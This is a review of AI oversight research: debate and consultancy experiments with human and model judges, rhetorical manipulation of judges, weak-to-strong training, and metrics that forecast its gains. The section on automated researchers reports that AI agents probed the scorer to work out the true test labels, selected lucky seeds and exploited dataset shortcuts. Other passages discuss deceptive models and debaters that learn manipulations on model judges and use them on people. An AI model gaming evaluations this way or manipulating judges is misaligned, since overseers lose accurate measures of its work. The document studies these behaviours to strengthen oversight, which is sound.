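This is higher than p only if W/R is greater than p/(1 − p). If a model is right 75% of the time, people must reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. In this experiment, they overruled 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers (37.5%). Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, so the ratio was about two. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

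In 20 of those 72 successes, the judge contributed little because the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the judge caught the model in a contradiction or pieced together an answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive or consistently mistaken model might not contradict itself.

The second experiment gave people far more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks and spending about 20 minutes on web research per question. In a form of open consultancy, all of them saw GPT-4's answer and explanation. The answers were right 75% of the time. For half of the freelancers, GPT-4 also suggested six questions to research to check its answer. These suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely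 to help a non-expert's research.

Another ten people researched the questions without AI assistance. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own accuracy.

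After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second wave of the experiment, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one claim in GPT-4's explanation may have taken that as support for its conclusion. Alternatively, web searches may mislead people on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

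### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges for their beliefs about the subject, whereas Recchia's participants mainly had a belief about the model. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing scientific sources the researchers supplied, and judges could ask questions. The table gives accuracy before and after 448 debates and 448 assigned consultancies.

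| Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were only five points more accurate, which was not a significant difference. Debate helped both groups equally, raising accuracy by seven points in each. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The two groups had started with similar accuracy, perhaps because someone who believes that masks work may still not know whether a homemade cloth mask blocks less than a surgical one.

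Sessions were most damaging when a consultant argued for a wrong answer and the judge had begun with the right one. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Perhaps sceptics were more willing to distrust a confident consultant, though the experiment did not test this.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges who started with the wrong answer changed their minds 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the right one. About half of the judges who were initially right also gave way when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. These figures fit persuasion better than the paper's suggestion that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. The judges lacked a second speaker to tell them when not to change their minds.

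Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than judges scored after consultancy.

### Unfamiliar technologies and mistaken judges

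Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people had weaker opinions, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. They then chose between two specific statements on the same subject, one of them true, and read a single debate about them.

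In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The debater defending it pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this disagreement without expertise.

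In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while assigned consultancy lowered it from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy than it appears, because the debate group started ten points lower. Final scores were 53 out of 92 with debate and 39 out of 80 with consultancy, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in four if the methods were equally effective.

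Two other groups, who read debates alone before discussing them, provide better evidence that debate helped. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. "Corrected" means a judge moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and "misled" means the reverse.

| Group | People | Before | After | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
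| Later talked with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Later talked with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

With all three groups combined, the gain is about ten points instead of sixteen, but the estimate is based on many more people. Debates corrected more than twice as many judges as they misled, while consultancy corrected 16 and misled 18.

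Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs. They did not recruit people for holding false beliefs, but where the sample was uneven, they dropped responses at random from the larger group. This balance affected the average gain. In the main debate group, the share of correct answers rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 people with a false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 with a true one. The first group accounted for 11 of the 15 net corrections, so the average gain would probably have been about half as large among better-informed judges.

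However, judges with mistaken beliefs did not always become more accurate. In the consultancy group, people with false general beliefs had plenty of room to improve, but their accuracy fell from 37.5% to 34.4%.

The rules may also have favored the debater with the true answer. Debaters had to stay consistent with the general statement on their side, so the one with the false answer often had to defend a sweeping falsehood, such as that supersonic aircraft do not exist. A debater free to choose a subtler lie might have been harder to refute.

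### Does headroom explain the model judges?

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, and the results were much less consistent. Only two of the changes in the table are statistically significant, the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
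| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Carro and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the models had little room to improve because their training had probably covered the relevant facts, so a debate could add little. This does account for the small size of the gains. GPT-5.2 improved by under six points, but that closed 37% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28% for people in the main debate group. By that measure, the best model judge did at least as well as the humans.

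The opposite results for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 suggest that headroom cannot explain the losses. Gemma had the most room to improve but lost 25 points. A judge with more to learn also has less knowledge to help it resist a bad argument, and headroom measures only how much the judge has to learn.

The researchers also artificially created room for improvement by instructing the five commercial models to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten points and GPT-4o's by seven, but changed the other three models' accuracy by less than two. These models are poor stand-ins for mistaken people because they presumably still had the knowledge to answer most questions correctly, and because the researchers had told them both to keep to an assigned viewpoint and to revise it if given strong reasons.

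Without a debate, Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly, far more than the people who judged debates. Human judging is therefore worthwhile here only if the system might be deceiving the judges. Neither Carro nor Rahman compared debate with open consultancy. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

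### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Simple arithmetic explains the benefit of majority voting. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. People in the three debate groups were right 58.6% of the time after reading, so the formula predicts a majority accuracy of 62.8%, very close to the observed figure. Under this formula, voting helps only when judges are right more than half the time after the debate. If q is 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time. Discussion did not improve the human judges' accuracy, which was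 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Judges who share errors gain less from voting. Voting did not significantly improve panels of Sonnet 4 copies, and seven copies did no better than three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority gave way whether or not they were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges with different models and personas, but the experiment did not separate the effects of model and persona.

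The 2022 results hint at the same problem among people. On MMLU, voting added almost nine points when Bowman's participants worked alone but less than three when they had all consulted the same model, possibly because they had picked up the same mistakes from it.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether style could win a debate when the evidence stayed nearly the same. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and each gave three speeches. The judges had not read the story. The debaters could interpret its facts but not invent any.

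The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: framing the issue favourably early on, inserting logical fallacies, using technical jargon, or making the arguments longer with an extra supporting reason. They applied each technique sometimes to the side arguing for the truth and sometimes to the other side. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant alone, and there was no evidence that their effects differed. The experiment can therefore show that manipulation worked overall, but not which kind a developer should guard against.

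Liu and colleagues tried each rewritten debate on six model judges. They kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore overstates what jargon or padding would typically achieve. The selected debates may be more relevant to training than typical ones, because reinforcement learning also favours whatever has worked on a judge. The result suggests that a debater could find manipulations by practising on models and then use them successfully on people.

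Judges who correctly named the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may protect judges, but the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, so some judges may have named the side they had already rejected.

### When the truth has an advantage

Carro's debates corrected far more judges than they misled, which supports the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The detective stories give that hope almost no support, because judges identified the culprit about 52% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second.

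Liu and colleagues attribute the 22-point difference to speaking order. That may be right, but whoever accused the real culprit always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The stories where the correct accusation came first may also have been easier to solve.

People who judged debates about hidden QuALITY stories did far better than those who judged debates about the detective stories, so hidden information alone does not explain why the truthful side did so poorly in the detective stories. One verified passage could often settle a QuALITY question. In the detective stories, both sides argued from true facts, and the judge had to decide which interpretation was more plausible. An opponent can expose an invented fact by pointing to the text, but can only argue against an implausible reading of a real fact. The judge must then weigh one argument against another, which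 is where rhetoric can most influence the decision.

The judges' explanations are consistent with this. Of the 242 judges who gave one, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on matters such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, and some stories may have contained more decisive physical evidence than others. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for physical evidence makes them more accurate.

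## Weak-to-strong training on different kinds of task

Debate and critique are meant to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training instead uses a weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included, to train a stronger model, and relies on that model becoming more accurate than the labels. The stronger model has recovered between almost none and nearly all of the performance gap, depending on the task and the method.

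### Why a student can surpass its teacher

Burns and colleagues rely on the large model (the student) already having the skills a task needs, so labels from the small model (the teacher) only have to draw them out. Whether the student also copies the teacher's mistakes depends partly on whether those mistakes form a pattern.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 median functions as correct or incorrect and gets 200 wrong. If its mistakes follow no pattern that the student can recognise, the rule "the function returns the median" fits 800 labels, and the student is unlikely to find a rule that fits more, so it may learn the right rule and ignore the mistakes. But suppose the teacher never considers lists with an even number of items, and all 200 mistakes are functions that fail only on those lists. The rule "the function returns the median of odd-length lists" now fits all 1,000 labels. Training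 pushes the student to accept the faulty functions, even if it could have recognised them as faulty. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of students that the gain depends on which of the teacher's errors the student fails to filter out, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one.

Burns and colleagues found signs that students both filter out and imitate their teachers' errors. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to imitate. Early experiments with artificial errors also suggested that students gained more when the errors were harder to imitate.

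Students imitated their teachers more as training went on. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the reward modelling task described below often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires true labels. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits its labels should copy the teacher completely, giving a PGR of zero.

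On some of the language tasks, training on the teacher's faulty labels made the right answers easier to extract from the student's internal activations, even though the student's outputs still repeated some of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit a linear classifier to those activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student had trained on the faulty labels and 78% afterwards. Full training on true labels gave 82%.

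### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

These experiments date from 2023 and used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. There were three kinds of task:

- **Language.** The student answered yes-or-no versions of 22 standard benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text.
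- **Chess.** The student had to give the best first move in a puzzle.
- **Reward modelling.** The student predicted which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred. In RLHF, a model trained this way supplies the reward.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | Remedy that helped most | PGR with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 across the widest gap |
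| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 at best across small gaps | PGR falls | Training a chain of intermediate models | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Extra training on the text of the replies | Higher by 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but the capability gap between them poorly predicted how much of the possible gain the students made (the performance gap recovered, or PGR). Making the student larger while keeping the same teacher helped on language tasks but hurt on chess. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the language experiments with a few additional datasets and found a positive PGR on all but four datasets.

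The language tasks may have been unusually favourable. On many of the tasks that Burns and colleagues checked, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as full training. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge and needed little training to use it, perhaps because their initial training included similar questions. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modelling worked so much less well.

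### Why each remedy suited one task

The remedy for language tasks lets the student disagree with its teacher. Instead of training on the teacher's label alone, the student trains on a mixture:

Target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a 30% probability that a function is correct, while the student gives 90%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The target still favors the student's answer, although the teacher disagreed. Training on these targets greatly reduced how much the student copied the teacher's mistakes when it was much larger than the teacher. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training, presumably because their own answers were less reliable. EleutherAI tried several changes to the training and found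 possible gains only from a version of this method.

The remedy also depends on the form of the task. Burns and colleagues rounded the student's answers using a cut-off that counted half of each batch as positive, which suited their balanced yes-or-no questions. They considered this practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it would not apply directly to choosing a chess move.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used bootstrapping for chess puzzles. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This replaces one wide gap between supervisor and student with several narrow ones, which makes sense for chess because wide gaps lowered the performance gap recovered (PGR). Preliminary tests showed only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling, where widening the gap had not lowered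 PGR.

For reward modelling, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without any information about which replies people had preferred. The aim was to make the qualities of a good reply more prominent in the student's representations. Also stopping training at the ideal moment would have brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Part of the improvement from the first step may have come from the replies themselves, because people or stronger models had written some of them.

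### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how they had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for remedies in parallel. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The researchers used three sets of two-way questions: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and whether a program is right.

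Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Both scores come from test data that included datasets not used in training.

The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh chat data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the test data guided their search. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Some also worked out the true labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

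One method reached a PGR of 0.93 while getting much of its information about individual examples from the student. It looked for a direction in the student's activations along which the student judged a pair of replies consistently, whichever reply came first. Such a direction can separate replies into two groups without showing which group is better, so the method used the teacher's majority opinion to decide. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the direction agreed with the teacher's labels, and adjusted the student to give confident answers that did not depend on the order of the replies.

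### Transfer to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove any part of a method. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice the human-tuned baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

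Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained predictions (the answers the student gives before any training on the task), which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. They conclude that a method transfers only where the ability it relies on is also present. The best method's lower score on code fits this explanation too, but the evidence covers only two methods on two tasks, and mathematics and code differ in many other ways.

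The data had a further problem. Wen and colleagues had originally built all three tasks for the agents to work on, but the agents found shortcuts in two of them:

- **Mathematics.** The most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could choose it without consulting the teacher or using what the student knew.
- **Code.** Different language models had written the programs. The agents grouped programs by their apparent author and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests and ran the programs.

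These shortcuts produced high scores that did not measure learning from a weak teacher. The shortcuts also worked on the separate test problems, so testing on unfamiliar data would not have exposed them. The researchers therefore limited the search to chat preferences and used mathematics and code only to check transfer. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used shortcuts.

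When the tasks are used only for transfer, the agents cannot deliberately exploit the shortcuts, but the patterns are still in the data. A student trained on labelled programs could learn, without anyone intending it, that a certain style of code tends to be correct. The score of 0.47 on code may therefore include some gain that would vanish if every program had the same author. A student is less likely to learn the mathematics shortcut this way, because it requires comparing several answers to the same problem.

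### A trial on production data

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. The best version gained half a point on held-out data, which was within the noise. The researchers say this method had scored 0.78 in the search, but Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method. If the researchers are right, no one has reported testing the 0.97 method in production.

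The method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own preferences. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and labels reply B as better, but the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The corrected label favours A. If the student had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be 0.32, and the label would still favour B. The calculation therefore barely changes the teacher's labels when the student's preferences are weak, but it would overturn correct labels if those preferences were strong and mistaken. This may be how a method that relies on untrained predictions can make performance on code worse.

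In the production trial, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they had the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first, and they think a richer method might have produced a clearer signal. If so, the usable signal depends on how the model is asked as well as on the model and the task, and a more capable model will not necessarily provide more of it.

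Another explanation is that the agents had searched on only one dataset. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, later used similar agents, without weak labels, to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. Methods that the agents developed on several benchmarks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but searching on a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalized. The production trial does not show whether the cause was the single dataset or a weak signal in the student.

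Preference data may also transfer badly for reasons unrelated to the search. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on preferences from one dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality. Students that beat their teachers on the training dataset often gained little on the others. The researchers suspected that training had replaced broadly useful representations with ones specific to the dataset, so they penalised the student for moving too far from its original activations. The penalty gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even so, one student that beat its teacher by 0.3 points on the dataset it was trained on was 2.6 points worse than the teacher on another.

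### A signal the student can already use

These results suggest that weak-to-strong training works when the student can already distinguish right from wrong answers in a form the training method can use. The teacher then only has to indicate that distinction, which takes much less knowledge than making it correctly every time.

The best evidence comes from keeping the task fixed and varying how much pre-training the student has had. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 snapshots of two models of about 7 billion parameters from successive points in pre-training. They trained each snapshot on a 1-billion-parameter teacher's labels for helpfulness or harmlessness. Early snapshots did not outperform the teacher, but later ones did, and the gains eventually levelled off.

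Success also correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could predict the right answers from a snapshot's activations. Part of that relationship is built into the experiment, because Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of the frozen model. The weak-to-strong student was therefore itself a linear classifier of the same activations, trained on worse labels.

A student model's predictions before weak-to-strong training are a convenient test of what it knows about a task, but they can miss relevant knowledge. In one experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled pictures to train a newer vision model. The newer model had never seen a category label, so it could not name any category beforehand. After training on AlexNet's labels, it reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and 74.9% for the same model trained on correct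 labels. It had already learned representations that separated the categories, and AlexNet's faulty labels were enough to teach it their names.

A model may be able to draw a distinction that it would not choose for itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method that used no labels failed because the model had no information about this preference. The model could presumably have spotted the word easily, so fairly inaccurate labels from a teacher might have been enough to convey the preference.

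A low starting score can also be misleading. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a large model initially scored 38.9% on the GPQA science questions, while its small teacher, a specialist in mathematics, scored 51.8%. After training with that teacher on mathematics alone, the large model scored 54.4%. The same training lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 26.3 to 25.9. The paper suggests that the large model had absorbed the teacher's limitations, but the drop is very small.

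A model can learn a prominent feature of the task instead of the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or labels for easy examples only. Adding a cue related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points, while a grammatical cue usually lowered it by less than two. The methods tended to pick up whichever feature was most prominent in the model, regardless of the prompt. A weak teacher could direct the student back to the truth, but not if the teacher's own mistakes also favoured flattering answers.

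A usable signal does not guarantee success either. The chess students had seen many games by fairly strong players in their initial training, and could solve some puzzles without further help. When the teacher was much weaker, training on its moves sometimes pushed the students towards weaker play, leaving them worse than the same models without that training.

Failures like this are compatible with the signal being necessary. There would be stronger evidence against this if a student beat its teacher on a task where neither its predictions nor its activations had contained any trace of the right answers beforehand. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that theorists have obtained gains without initial training in some simplified settings, so the requirement is not universal, though it may still hold for language models in practice.

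Researchers could use Wen's code task to test more directly whether the second method failed mainly because the student's untrained predictions were weak. They would remove the clues to who wrote each program and replace the 4-billion-parameter student with one whose untrained predictions on code are as good as the original student's on mathematics. If the second method still made performance worse, weak predictions could not be the main reason it had failed.

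## Forecasting weak-to-strong gains from data and models

A developer would like to know how much a student will gain over its teacher before training it, or at least before relying on it where nobody has true labels. Researchers have proposed several quantities that might help forecast this. Some estimate the gain itself, while others estimate only the student's final error or which of several teachers would be best.

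### Disagreement that remains after training

Burns and colleagues had observed larger gains where students disagreed more with their teachers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into an inequality for tasks whose answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility. They call the student's remaining disagreement with its teacher the misfit. Every term is a mean squared difference on fresh examples:

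Student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. In an invented example, two molecules both have a true solubility of 5, and the teacher predicts 9 and 3. The teacher's error is (16 + 4)/2, or 10. The student's representation does not distinguish the two molecules, so the student must predict the same value for both, and the closest it can get to the teacher is 6. The misfit is (9 + 9)/2, or 9, and the student's error is 1. The student reproduces the teacher's overestimate of the average but not the false difference between the molecules.

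The reason is geometric. Each pair of predictions is a point on a plane with one axis per molecule. The student can only predict the same value for both molecules, so its point must lie on the diagonal, and training moves it to the point there nearest the teacher. The line from the teacher to that point meets the diagonal at a right angle. The truth is also on the diagonal, so the teacher, student and truth form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives 10 = 9 + 1.

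The proof relies on three conditions:

- **The truth is within the student's reach.** Some setting of the student's trainable part gives the right answers.
- **The student's options form a convex set.** The average of any two functions it can learn is also a function it can learn. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer, but generally not when it changes the whole network.
- **The student finds the best fit to the teacher over all possible data.** With a limited sample, the inequality gains an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

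The first condition determines whether disagreement indicates a gain. Suppose the true values are 9 and 3, as the teacher predicted. The student still predicts 6 for both and the misfit is still 9, but now the teacher has no error and the misfit measures the student's loss. The inputs and both models' predictions are the same as before, so only true labels could distinguish the two cases.

Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal in simulations when they used the better network as the teacher. They also saw it with an eight-layer student and a two-layer teacher after they cut the pre-training data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With less data, the larger network learned the poorer representation, so size alone did not determine which model was stronger.

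On three sets of real molecules, the gain followed the misfit closely. Charikar and colleagues suggest comparing students trained by different teachers and choosing the one with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit. For predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student chosen this way was the best of eight, and the rule's ranking of all eight had a correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking, calculated from the published figures. But every student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple inequality allows. The rule also requires the teacher's true error, and a developer with the labels to measure that could usually test the students on them directly.

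### Extending misfit to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments ask for a category. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar inequality for classification, with misfit measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student gives probability p to an answer and the teacher gives q, then:

Misfit = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

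If the student gives a function a 90% chance of being correct and the teacher gives it 30%, the misfit is 0.79. Swapping the two probabilities gives 1.03. The proof requires the student to minimise the first version, but ordinary training minimises the second. The proof also requires the student to average the outputs of k classifiers built on the same representation, and the inequality has an error term that shrinks as 1/√k.

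The experiments used k = 100. On four language datasets, a GPT-2 teacher labelled data for three larger GPT-2 models. The larger students disagreed more with the teacher and had lower loss on the true labels. Students of the image classifier AlexNet showed the same pattern. However, the misfit consistently overestimated the students' gain.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju trace much of this to the first condition, because even students trained on true labels still had a noticeable loss. When they measured errors against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, instead of against the true labels themselves, gain and misfit nearly matched. That correction requires true labels. The guarantee also applies to loss, which can fall without accuracy rising. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out a fifth dataset, on human preferences, because models in an earlier replication did no better than guessing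 on it. A forecast would be particularly useful for preference data, where Burns and colleagues' students recovered little of the gap.

### Examples that contain two patterns

Misfit can be measured only after the student is trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) instead look for a property of the training data that predicts weak-to-strong gains.

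Suppose a teacher labels functions that are meant to compute a median. It recognises functions that don't sort the list, but guesses when a function's only fault is mishandling lists with an even number of items. Some functions have both faults, and the teacher correctly labels them "incorrect" because of the missing sort. A student that can also detect the even-length fault can learn from these examples to reject functions with that fault alone. Shin and colleagues call examples that contain both patterns overlaps, and they call the share of overlaps in the data the overlap density.

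Nobody marks these patterns in real data, so the researchers estimate them in two steps:

1. They treat the examples on which the teacher is least confident as containing only the harder pattern.
2. They compare each remaining example's representation with those of the low-confidence examples, and count the ones that align closely with any of them as overlaps.

An algorithm sets both cut-offs by detecting a break in the scores. The procedure needs no true labels beyond those used to train the teacher, but the teacher must have low confidence on examples it cannot judge reliably. A teacher that failed to account for even-length lists would accept the faulty functions with high confidence, and the first step would miss them.

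To test the idea, Shin and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach Llama 3 8B on 19 language datasets. They varied the share of overlap examples in the training sets from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share, and the researchers describe three regimes. With few overlaps, the student could do worse than its teacher. With more, it matched the teacher or did slightly better, and with many, its accuracy approached that of a student trained on true labels. In simulations, the improvement came mainly on examples with only the harder pattern, as the explanation predicts.

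This is good evidence that overlaps help, but weaker evidence that their density can forecast gains. The regimes have no fixed boundaries, and the researchers attribute poor results to either too few overlaps or errors in detecting them. A developer with a new dataset could not tell from its estimated density which regime to expect. The amount of data also varied in some comparisons, because a dataset with few overlaps yields only a small training set when a high share of overlaps is required.

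Shin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between sources of data. Their algorithm samples each source, then favours those with a high estimated density or few samples so far. On a set of product reviews and a set of questions about dialogues, it produced better students than random sampling. The researchers had created the two sources, with densities of 0.9 and 0.1, using the same detection procedure that the algorithm used to tell them apart, so naturally occurring sources would be a harder test.

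### Comparing representations before training

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, need neither a trained student nor true labels. They compare how the two models represent the same unlabelled examples. Their target is the student's shortfall, the mean squared difference between its predictions after training on the teacher's labels and after training on true ones. For n examples with true answers y, they prove that under certain conditions:

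Shortfall ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

P_w picks out the part of the answers y that the teacher can learn from the main components of its representation, so (I − P_w)y is the teacher's error. P_s then picks out the part of that error that the student can represent and will therefore copy. Without y, the researchers calculate how large this copied error could be for any answers of a given overall size. This worst case may depend on a pattern unrelated to the task.

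One of their examples shows why the student can drop the rest of the error. The true answers have a variance of 1, and the teacher's main feature is 60% signal and 40% noise. After training, the teacher predicts 0.6 times the truth plus some noise, for an error of 0.4. The student has a clean version of the feature, plus many irrelevant features that it uses to memorise the teacher's noise on the training examples. The memorised noise has almost no effect on new examples, so the student predicts about 0.6 times the truth, for an error of 0.16.

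The example also shows that misfit should be measured on fresh examples, where the mean squared disagreement between student and teacher is 0.24, exactly the difference between 0.4 and 0.16. On the training examples, the two agree almost perfectly, which would suggest no gain.

Xue and colleagues tested the measure in three settings, each with one student and many teachers:

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | What training changed |
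|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Properties of molecules | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | Language | Final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Language | Whole model |

They report a strong correlation between the measure and the student's error in all three settings. The result in the last setting is the most impressive, because full training violates the theory's assumption of fixed representations. With molecules, the measure also distinguished between teachers more finely than model size did.

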